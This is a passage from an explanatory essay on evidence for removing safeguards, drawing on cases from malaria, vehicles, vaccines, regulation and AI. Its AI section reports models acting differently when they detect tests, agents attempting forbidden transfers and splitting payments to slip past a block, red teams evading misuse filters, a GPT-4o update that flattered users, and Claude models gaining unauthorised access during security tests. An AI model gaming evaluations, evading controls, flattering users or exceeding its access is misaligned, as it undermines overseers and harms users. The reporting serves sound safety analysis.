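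A low case count was misleading because it didn't show whether malaria would return once spraying stopped. Malaria spreads when each case leads to more than one other on average. Spraying pushes that number below one by killing mosquitoes, but it usually doesn't change the climate, housing and breeding sites that determined the number before spraying began. When the spraying stops, the number goes back up, and a few remaining or imported cases are enough to start an epidemic. Sri Lanka's cases grew about fivefold a year between 1964 and 1969.

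Some of the evidence is weaker. Cohen and colleagues collected 273 suggested causes for the 75 resurgences, but only 45 had detailed analysis behind them. Of those, 27 were weakened programmes, so the main finding still holds among the better-supported causes, though less strongly. Some places had new drug resistance or large movements of people at the same time. The most convincing cases are those in which control was later restored. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes how malaria returned quickly in Uganda after a successful programme ended, and how resumed spraying brought it back under control.

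However, we can't tell from these cases how often ending a malaria programme is harmless. Cohen and colleagues started with resurgences and looked for their causes, so their search would not have included countries that stopped spraying and had no resurgence. That 91% of resurgences followed a weakened programme does not mean that 91% of weakened programmes, or even most, led to a resurgence.

A year later, Smith, Cohen and colleagues (2013) supplied much of what was missing in *A sticky situation* by listing countries that had tried to eliminate malaria and checking which of them appeared among the resurgences.

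| Result of the elimination attempt | Countries | Later had a resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Succeeded | 50 | 4 (8%) |

Few of the 50 successful countries still do much to suppress transmission, although they have mosquitoes that can carry malaria and travellers continue to bring it in. Most of them therefore gave up measures such as mass spraying without a known resurgence. This would be hard to tell from the list of 75 resurgences alone.

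Smith and colleagues also examined what happened when travellers brought malaria back. In 30 of the successful countries, they found records of 249,250 imported cases and only 4,993 caught locally. They estimate that each case led to about 0.04 new ones on average, so a hundred imported cases would cause about four more before the infection died out.

These travellers act as a natural test of whether a country still needs to spray. Each imported case could spread, and the number of local cases shows whether the remaining protection is enough to prevent that. Sri Lanka's 17 cases in 1963 could not have shown this, because the country was still spraying then.

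It isn't clear why elimination has lasted so well. The successful countries started out richer and with less malaria, although Smith and colleagues find that these differences don't fully explain the results. Towns may have grown over the mosquitoes' breeding sites, and better houses may have kept them out. The successful countries also kept other safeguards. Their clinics treat people with malaria promptly and investigate each case to check for local spread. So the results don't show that a country can safely drop all its safeguards once malaria has gone, or that a poor country with intense transmission would be equally secure after eliminating it.

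### What the cases have in common

In three of the cases, the danger was still present when the safeguard ended, and people could have found this out. In Japan the bacterium was still infecting hundreds of people a year, in Tempe pedestrians were still crossing between junctions, and in Sri Lanka mosquitoes could still spread malaria. Those who wanted to end the safeguard pointed to low numbers that it had helped produce, or had practical reasons unrelated to the danger.

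NASA and American health officials both asked what the danger would be without their safeguards. NASA looked for life in the lunar samples, and the officials weighed deaths from the smallpox vaccine against the likely damage from an imported case. If the officials were wrong, they could still find patients and vaccinate their contacts. Most countries that eliminated malaria kept a similar fallback in their clinics.

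Several of the failures involved more than one removal. Uber disabled the automatic brakes and removed the second employee from its test cars, which left it depending on a distracted driver, much as the Therac-25 depended on its software. Japan stopped vaccinating babies, and then parents lost confidence in the vaccine. If the Federal Reserve's account is correct, American bank rules and bank supervision weakened at the same time. Someone looking at each change separately could have argued that the other safeguard would be enough.

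How quickly people could undo the removal also mattered. Uber stopped testing the day after the crash and needed nine months to make its cars compatible with Volvo's brakes. *Understanding COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy among the General Population in Japan* notes that vaccination in Japan stayed low even after supplies resumed.

These similarities suggest what to check before removing a safeguard, but they come from a few well-known cases. Other people may have removed safeguards for equally poor reasons without causing harm. If so, the well-known cases make poor reasoning look more closely tied to bad results than it is.

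### Why no list of cases gives a failure rate

We mostly hear about removals that went wrong. The NTSB spent 20 months investigating the crash in Tempe because someone had died. If the woman had crossed a minute later, there would have been no investigation, and few people outside Uber would have known that the company had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking. Thousands of organisations drop checks, guards and procedures every year without anyone writing a report about it.

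This is a form of *selection bias*, which arises when the way cases get into a collection is related to the result someone wants to study. It can distort a list enormously. Suppose a researcher finds ten published accounts of removed safeguards, eight of which describe serious harm. The true failure rate depends on how much likelier people are to write about a harmful removal than a harmless one:

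odds of harm among all removals = odds of harm in the list ÷ how many times likelier a harmful removal is to be written about

Eight harmful cases and two harmless ones give odds of 4 to 1. The same list is therefore compatible with very different failure rates.

| How many times likelier people are to write about a harmful removal | Share of all removals that did serious harm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
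| 80 | About 5% |
| 800 | About 0.5% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the answer surely differs between fields. A longer list wouldn't help if its cases came to light in the same way, because 800 harmful cases out of 1,000 would produce the same three rows.

The opposite bias is also possible. If a removal causes harm slowly, or causes a few extra cases of a common illness, people may never connect the harm with the removal, and will count the removal as harmless. Smallpox vaccination and the lunar quarantine are well documented partly because they were famous programmes. A small hospital that drops a useful check and has one more death every few years as a result is unlikely to appear on either list.

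To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to start with a list of removals and follow every one. Smith and colleagues came close to this for malaria by starting from a list of elimination programmes. Researchers could follow the removal of Calgary's fluoride and of federal preclearance in the same way because the dates were public. A regulator could do this more generally by recording every safety rule it repeals and every exemption it grants, along with the harm it expects and the date by which that harm should be visible. The record would include the removals that did no harm, which people otherwise have little reason to remember.

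Even a reliable failure rate may not apply to a different kind of case. An 8% rate among countries that had eliminated malaria doesn't help predict what will happen if a factory removes the interlock from a press, and it would be a poor guide for a country where mosquitoes bite all year and clinics are weak. The manager would need the rate for similar presses, and would still have to find out whether anyone reaches into this one.

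## What evidence do AI developers and regulators have about their safeguards?

Unlike the factory manager, AI developers can run the same model on the same tasks with and without a safeguard. Suppose a developer has a filter that blocks requests for help with computer attacks. The developer sends the model 1,000 such requests with the filter on and gets 20 useful answers, then sends them again with the filter off and gets 700. On those requests, the filter stopped 680 useful answers. For behaviour in tests, this comparison avoids Holland's fundamental problem of causal inference.

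Such a test harms nobody, because the answers never leave the developer's computers. Outsiders can also run it if the developer cooperates. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, evaluated some of them with their developers' filters switched off.

Stopping 680 answers would prevent fewer than 680 attacks, because many people who ask for such help would never act on it. Others, when refused, will reword the request or turn to another company's model. If everyone with bad intentions did that successfully, the filter would still stop 680 answers but prevent no attacks.

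A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Suppose a developer uses a monitor to stop a model from tampering with files. If the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, switching off the monitor in a test will make no difference, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the monitor is unnecessary. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors in 2026 that Claude might change its behaviour when it detects an evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results tell us much about any setting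 other than the one tested.

### Attempted and completed violations

An AI *agent* is a model that can act through software tools, for example by sending payments. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two agents in a simulated bank. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, which anyone can download. The bank's rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger sum into several transfers.

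Each model received each request in three set-ups. In one, the model could only write. In another, it could make transfers, but the software blocked any that broke the rules. In the third, the software recorded forbidden transfers but let them through.

Llama often tried to break the rules once it had tools, though it never proposed doing so when it could only write. On requests that required some arithmetic first, it attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with the block on and completed one in 41% of runs with the block off.

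A bank that counted only completed violations would have recorded none from Llama while the block was on, because the simulation assumes that the block catches every attempt. It would also have recorded none from a model that never tried to break the rules. The bank could tell the two models apart only by logging attempts, just as demands on the press are logged. If it removed the block because it had recorded no violations, it could expect Llama to complete a violation in about four in ten requests of this kind.

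The better measure of the block's effect is the difference in Llama's rate of completed violations, which was 41% without the block and zero with it. Yu and colleagues instead compare the 41% with the 82% rate of attempted violations when the block was on, and read the gap as the share of unsafe intentions that the block suppressed. The gap can't show that, because the 41% comes from the set-up in which the software blocked nothing. Llama may have acted differently in the two set-ups. In an example from the study, it tried to send $2,000 at once when the block was on, and split the sum into two payments of $1,000 when it was off.

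That example also shows how a log of attempts can miss violations. A limit on the size of each transfer would not stop two payments of $1,000, so a bank that logged only blocked transfers would have no record that the agent had broken the rule against splitting transfers.

The rates depended heavily on the wording of the request. With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to in 12% of runs when the request described an emergency, but in 85% when the request called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral never did so on plain requests, but did in 76% of runs with the internal-adjustment wording. Yu and colleagues designed these requests as stress tests and expect lower rates in ordinary use. Both models are much older than the best models of late 2026. A bank would therefore have to log what its own agents attempt on its customers' requests.

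### From hours of testing to an estimate of risk

A developer still has to work out how much real-world harm a safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how one might do this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The one in the paper is for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a *novice*, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

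The developer asks experts to write a set of requests that such a novice would need to make. It then pays a *red team*, people who try to get past the safeguards, to obtain useful answers to those requests. The developer records how long each member spends evading the safeguards and how many requests they get answered, and grades each answer against what the model would give without safeguards.

Banning the testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Together, these results give a curve showing how many hours of evasion it takes to get a given number of answers.

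The next step turns hours into risk. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage done by a successful one. The chance that an attempt succeeds after time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the *uplift*, the extra harm the assistant would cause.

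Safeguards enter the calculation by using up people's time. If a novice makes Q requests a week, r requests normally take r/Q weeks. With safeguards, they take a further E(r) weeks of evasion, which comes from the red team's results. The novice then has the same chance of success as before, but reaches it later:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 novices make an attempt each year and each gives up after 30 weeks. The red team finds that every week of useful answers takes another two weeks of evasion, so a novice gets only ten weeks of useful help before giving up. Suppose also that ten weeks with an unguarded assistant gives a 2% chance of success.

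| | Chance that 30 weeks of effort succeeds | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10% | 10 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 2% | 2 |

The safeguarded assistant adds one success a year, and the developer compares the damage from that success with a limit it set in advance. To find out whether the safeguards are needed, we would instead compare the last two rows, which show that the safeguards prevent eight successes a year.

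The assistant could pass this test on the day of its release and become dangerous later, if someone published a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. So the red team keeps working after release, and the developer promises to fix any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak suddenly appearing that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to complete an attempt. The developer's plan depends on this quiet period lasting longer than a month. It would fail for a harm that someone could cause in a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

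They also call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and admit that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose cautious figures. But too much caution can amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies with safeguards they don't need.

The least certain inputs are the ones the red team can't measure, such as how many people make an attempt each year, which experts have to guess. If ten people a year make an attempt instead of 100, every figure in the last column falls by a factor of ten, and the safeguards prevent 0.8 successes instead of eight.

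The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, partly because the models of early 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing. A developer could not simply reuse that reasoning now, given what Anthropic has told its investors.

Companies have become better at measuring how well their safeguards resist attack. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated red team that searches for ways past its biological weapons filters. The company aimed to match everything that the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme could find, and said in October that it had. This is useful evidence about the strength of the filters, although Anthropic assessed the result itself. It doesn't measure how many people would misuse the model without the filters.

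### The biology trial

The safety case also needs an estimate of how much an unguarded assistant helps a novice. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to do laboratory work in biology, some with AI models from mid-2025 and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

The trial was too small to show that the models gave no useful help or that developers could drop their biology filters. The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 in the AI group and five out of 76 in the other group, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would have needed about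 320 people in each group for an 80% chance.

The counts are some evidence against a large effect. They are about two and a half times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the completion rate, so someone who had given a doubling a 50% chance would lower that to about 28%. However, when Hong and colleagues combined results from the separate laboratory tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have hindered novices slightly or helped them a great deal.

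The trial also tested models that were out of date when the results appeared. Anthropic (2026) describes this as a general problem. It supported a large laboratory trial but calls the results ambiguous, especially because developers release more powerful models before such studies finish. The company's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe without filters. But it doesn't think those tests are enough to show that the risk is high.

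Anthropic has kept its biology filters on in the meantime, without knowing whether they are needed. The filters can also refuse legitimate researchers, so keeping them has a downside if they turn out to be useless. The trial doesn't show whether that would be worse than removing filters that are needed. Because its participants were novices, it also can't show how much an assistant would help people with some training. They might gain more because they already know how to work in a laboratory, or less because they need less help.

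### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

Developers sometimes learn what a safeguard was doing by accidentally weakening it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In May, OpenAI said it thought new *reward signals* had weakened the influence of its main one, which had been limiting flattery. Reward signals score a model's answers during training, and the model learns to give answers that score well. One of the new signals was based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

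Nobody had decided to remove a safeguard. The main signal served many purposes, and its role in limiting flattery became obvious only when it lost influence. Similarly, nobody understood what the Therac-20's fuses were preventing until someone investigated the Therac-25.

OpenAI could have found this out before the release, because it had both versions of the model and could give them the same prompts. It compared them, and the new version did well in tests and in trials with a small group of users. But none of the tests before release was designed to measure flattery. Some expert testers had said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the measurements looked good.

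This explanation is the company's own early assessment, and the company had made several changes at once. Still, the timing makes it clear that the update caused the flattery. Flattery shows up in ordinary conversations, and ChatGPT had so many users that people noticed within days. A weakened safeguard against a rare harm could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

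A promise can also be a safeguard, but a company can't test its effect by comparing itself with an identical company that didn't make the promise. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached one of these levels, and Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put them in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it published a third version of the policy without that promise.

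Anthropic had never announced a pause under the policy, but that doesn't show that the promise to pause was doing nothing. A company that builds its safeguards in time never has to pause, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons, which it switched on in May 2025. Similarly, a fall in objections couldn't show that preclearance was doing nothing.

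The company said it made the change partly because its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold and because governments had been slow to act. It also said that one company might be unable to carry out some of the strictest measures alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

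Kaplan argues that the safeguard wouldn't work, but none of this is evidence that the danger had gone away. If other companies would build the same dangerous model a few months later, a pause at Anthropic might not reduce the harm, and in that case the promise wasn't needed in the sense used here. The argument is coherent, but it depends on a prediction about what competitors and governments would do, and Anthropic had no past pause to judge it by.

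This argument leaves out the effect a pause could have had on others. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the governance institute GovAI, Williams and Freund note that a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the risk was serious, and might have prompted others to act. A published report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same force if the company carried on.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but still ended up cautiously favourable. The promise was never as firm as it sounded, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability without equivalent ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could mean an expensive pause. Williams and Freund think it better to be honest about a promise that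 the company probably wouldn't have kept. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard, and that it now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals. But the goals aren't binding, and the company largely judges its own progress.

Some critics object less to the new policy than to what Anthropic had let people believe about the old one. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One reader replied that employees had explicitly told them the company was bound to pause more than a dozen times. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to safety promises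 from any AI company.

The timing also raised suspicion, because in the same week the US Defense Secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic loosened its limits on using its models for weapons and mass surveillance. Duffy and Eadicicco say it isn't clear that the two events were connected. Anthropic was refusing to loosen those limits at the time.

### Other companies' promises, and a delay

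Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a July review of nine AI companies by seven outside experts, says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the review's grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+. It matters less for the finding about promises, since anyone can compare the old and new policies.

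Williams and Freund feared that other companies would follow Anthropic's example. The review doesn't establish whether the others did, or whether all four companies were responding to the same competition. Either way, promises that depend on competitors are not independent safeguards. If each of four companies will pause only while the other three would do the same, one company's withdrawal releases the others from their promises. The changes also make the effect of dropping a promise harder to measure, because fewer leading companies still have an unconditional promise to compare against.

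Concern about the pace of AI development grew in the autumn. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). In October, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had listed the lost promise among reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model.

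When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. At about the same time, the non-profit evaluator METR found that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay at Anthropic. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and raised the standards it had to meet before starting. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general releases.

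Anthropic slowed down voluntarily nine months after giving up its promise to do so. The delay is hard to reconcile with the argument made in February, because Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only months apart. A defender could say the delay shows that the promise was never needed. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and one short delay can't show what it would do in the harder case the promise was meant for, in which the safeguards weren't ready and the company badly wanted to go ahead anyway.

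### What regulators get to see

Regulators know much less about these safeguards than the companies do. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state regular summaries of their risk assessments. In the European Union, a code of practice asks for similar "Safety and Security Reports". Williams and Freund think the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes contain broadly the same information. Under both the California law and the EU code, regulators receive the company's own assessment of its risks.

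SB 53 also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to California's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

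Of the four kinds of incident, only a model's deception can count as a near miss, because the other three require harm. A filter that blocks 10,000 requests for help with a weapon has had many demands, possibly 10,000, and the developer need not report any of them. The state could therefore learn as little from an absence of incident reports as the factory manager could from a blank injury log.

Even a real failure may fall outside the law's definition. The Korea Times mentions four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. Nobody was physically injured, so the law would probably have covered the incidents only if the models had also deceived Anthropic. The public knows about the incidents because Anthropic disclosed them.

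New York's RAISE Act will add further duties from January 2027. The Trump administration, however, cancelled an earlier requirement for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary 308-word agreement at the White House to monitor their models and work with an outside auditor or evaluator. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the agreement "no substitute for hard law".

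Outside evaluators can provide some of the missing evidence. Anthropic has given six external researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. But NPR reports that evaluators work without uniform rules, have less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

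The missing records often already exist. In the safety case described by Clymer and colleagues, filters log every request they block, and a person reviews the most serious ones. A regulator with those logs could ask how many blocked requests were genuine attempts at misuse and how close any came to succeeding, as the NRC does for reactors. In November Amodei proposed a law that would require independent testing and place evaluators inside AI companies with employee-like access. These evaluators could read the logs, which SB 53 does not require companies to hand over.

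## Who should have to prove what before a safeguard is removed?

Anthropic kept its biology filters and dropped its promise to pause, though the evidence was too weak to show whether either safeguard was needed. In such cases, the outcome depends on who has the *burden of proof*, meaning which side loses if neither can prove its case.

After ten years without an injury, the factory manager thinks there is a 48.8% chance that the press needs its interlock. Whether the interlock stays depends on what the company requires managers to prove. One company might let managers remove an interlock only if they are at least 95% sure that the press doesn't need it, so this one would stay. Another might keep an interlock only if managers are at least 95% sure that the press does need it, so this one would go.

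### Two ways to be wrong

| | Removing a needed interlock | Keeping a useless one |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Operators, and the factory if it compensates them | The factory, and perhaps its customers |
| How people find out | Someone is injured, after ten years on average | They usually don't |
| What they can undo | They can refit the interlock but can't restore a hand | They can remove it at any time but don't get the money back |

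The people who pay for a safeguard are often not the people it protects. In *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, tells US agencies to examine this problem. On the press, for example, the manager would get the savings from removing the safeguard, while the operators would take the risk.

Some safeguards injure people, so keeping an unneeded one is not always the safer mistake. A factory that keeps a useless interlock loses only money, but the smallpox vaccine was killing about nine Americans a year before routine vaccination ended, and those deaths were as irreversible as any caused by removing a safeguard that was still needed.

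Spending money on a useless safeguard can also lead to deaths if the money could have paid for a better one. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) cites a 1996 estimate by Graham and Tammy Tengs that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving its spending on lifesaving measures to where it would do the most good. That is a reason to remove useless safeguards, although a factory that removes an interlock may not spend the savings on safety.

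### When does the interlock pay for itself?

Suppose the interlock costs £10,000 a year in lost output, testing and repairs. On the invented figures used so far, it prevents 0.095 accidents a year if the press needs it and 0.00095 if it doesn't. If the manager's belief that it is needed is p, the expected number of accidents it prevents each year is

0.095p + 0.00095(1 − p)

Dividing £10,000 by this number gives the *break-even* point, the cost of an accident at which the interlock just pays for itself.

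| Belief that the interlock is needed | Expected accidents prevented per year | Keeping it pays if an accident costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.095 | £105,000 |
| 48.8% | 0.047 | £214,000 |
| 27% | 0.026 | £378,000 |
| 0% | 0.00095 | £10.5 million |

If an accident costs £300,000, a manager with a 48.8% belief should keep the interlock, because it prevents about £14,000 of losses a year on average. But if the interlock had logged demands for those ten years and recorded none, the manager's belief would be about 27%. The interlock would then prevent only about £7,900 a year, and the manager should remove it.

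If an accident costs less than £105,000, the manager doesn't need any evidence about demands, because the interlock isn't worth its cost even if the press certainly needs it. The manager doesn't need evidence above £10.5 million either, because the interlock is then worth keeping even if the press doesn't need it.

The same figures show how sure the manager needs to be:

break-even belief = cost of keeping a useless interlock ÷ (cost of keeping a useless one + cost of removing a needed one)

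If an accident costs £300,000, keeping a useless interlock costs a net £9,715 a year, which is the £10,000 spent on it minus the £285 of losses it still prevents. Removing a needed one saves £10,000 but causes £28,500 of losses, a net cost of £18,500. Removal therefore breaks even when the probability that the interlock is needed is 9,715 ÷ 28,215, or about 34%. A company that insists on 95% certainty before removing an interlock is acting as if wrongly removing one cost 19 times as much as wrongly keeping one, but here it costs about twice as much.

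The calculation can go wrong if the manager counts only some of the costs. Suppose the factory pays £90,000 after an accident and the injured operator bears the other £210,000 in lost earnings and the lost use of a hand. A manager who counted only the factory's share would remove the interlock even if the press certainly needed it.

### Break-even analysis in government

US agencies use the same method when they can't put a figure on a rule's benefits. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of rules, recommends it under the name *threshold analysis*. The 2003 version of the circular is now in force. The budget office rewrote it in 2023, but the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required the office to bring back the earlier version.

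Agencies often have to fall back on such methods. Graham and Noe cite a survey of 106 major rules issued from 2010 to 2013, which found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. Someone who later wants to repeal one of the other 104 has no complete estimate of what it was supposed to achieve.

The choice of circular matters most for safeguards against slow harms, because the two versions give future costs different weights. Analysts count a cost for less the further in the future it falls, reducing it by an annual percentage called the *discount rate*. The 2003 version has agencies show their results at both 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. A harm that will cost $1 million in 50 years, such as liver cancer in someone infected at birth, counts as about $372,000 today at 2%, $228,000 at 3% and $34,000 at 7%. A safeguard that is clearly worth its cost at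 2% can therefore look like a waste of money at 7%.

Stewart and Mueller, an engineer and a political scientist, applied break-even analysis to the full-body scanners at American airports. On their average figures, the scanners would be worth their cost only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise originate from US airports. To be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost, one would have to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year without them. Requiring that much certainty before keeping the scanners, instead of relying on the average, therefore at least triples the attack rate needed to justify them.

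This result is useful because people can now argue about the number of attacks instead of whether scanners feel worthwhile. But they need to know how many attacks there would be without scanners, and nobody can learn that from the records of airports that have them. The pair's later study of protecting airport terminals has the same problem. It found that relaxing some existing measures might make sense, as the journalist Gates (2014) reported.

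### When the probabilities are guesses

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who had run OIRA, proposed in 2014 that agencies rely on break-even analysis in nearly all cases where they can't quantify the benefits. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, replied that this may produce confident answers to the questions that agencies understand least. An agency that can't estimate a risk can still use break-even analysis if it is sure the risk is above or below the break-even point. But Farber questions why we should trust an agency's upper and lower limits when it knows too little to make an estimate.

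He is most worried about rare disasters. Suppose that 99 in every 100 press accidents cost £100,000, and the other one starts a fire that costs £20.1 million. The average cost is £300,000, so a manager who is 48.8% sure that the press needs the interlock should keep it. A manager who had heard only of ordinary accidents would use £100,000 and remove it, however sure they were that the press needed it.

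Farber points out that agencies have often failed to imagine the worst, such as a tsunami causing nuclear reactors to melt down. An agency that approves similar projects for years without a disaster may also become more confident that the danger is negligible. Its record without disasters then biases the estimate it uses in its break-even calculation.

Farber doesn't claim that the alternatives are always better, and he calls his conclusion tentative. A break-even calculation is still worth doing with poor inputs, because it shows which ones matter. If the answer changes when the manager's belief moves from 30% to 40%, the manager should look for better evidence or admit that the decision is based on a guess.

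### Who has the burden in American law?

When an agency wants to change an existing rule, OIRA tells it to compare the proposal with a future in which the rule stays. An agency that follows this advice has to estimate what harm a repeal would cause as well as what it would save.

The Supreme Court also requires federal agencies to give reasons for removing a safeguard. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule, not yet in effect, that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Court ruled against the administration in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The administration had worried that drivers would unhook the automatic belts, but it had never considered requiring airbags alone.

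Congress has no such burden. Under the Congressional Review Act, it can cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA, note that Congress can cancel a rule whose benefits exceed its costs. The agency then can't issue a similar rule without a new law, which would currently take 60 votes in the Senate. This makes a safeguard easier to remove than to restore. President Trump had signed 22 of these resolutions in his second term by early February 2026.

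His administration has also made repeal easier for agencies. The order that restored the old circular requires agencies to identify at least ten rules to repeal whenever they propose a new one, and it limits the total cost of rules without counting the harm they prevent. In October 2025 the budget office told agencies not to ask for public comment before repealing rules that are "facially unlawful", according to National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). Agencies have good reason to repeal unlawful rules, but those rules may still be preventing harm, and public comments are one way to find out.

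### Chesterton's fence

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't allow this until the first finds out what the fence is for.

The rule takes little effort to follow and prevents some bad mistakes. If AECL's engineers had asked why the Therac-20's fuses kept blowing, they might have learned that its hardware was stopping overdoses. But knowing what a safeguard is for isn't enough to justify removing it. Uber's engineers, for example, knew what Volvo's automatic brakes were for when they switched them off.

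The original purpose may also be the wrong thing to look for, because even a perfect description of it can leave out part of what a safeguard does. OpenAI's main reward signal helped limit flattery, though OpenAI didn't create it just for that. Smallpox vaccination also helped prevent mpox, though that wasn't why doctors gave it.

A more serious problem is that some fences never had a use. Taken literally, Chesterton's rule protects these most, because nobody can ever explain what they are for. Others had a use that no one wrote down. If an organisation has 1,000 old procedures and each takes two weeks to research, one employee would need about 40 years to research them all, while colleagues kept adding new ones. Under a workable version of the rule, reviewers would ask why someone put the fence up, accept "by mistake" as an answer, and limit the time they spend looking. The limit should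 depend on how much harm removing the fence could cause.

### The precautionary principle

Under a strong version of the *precautionary principle*, people who want to do something that might cause serious harm must show that it is safe, even if nobody has proved that it is dangerous. A group of scientists and campaigners endorsed this version at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998. In the case of the press, the manager would have to show that nobody will be hurt once the interlock is gone.

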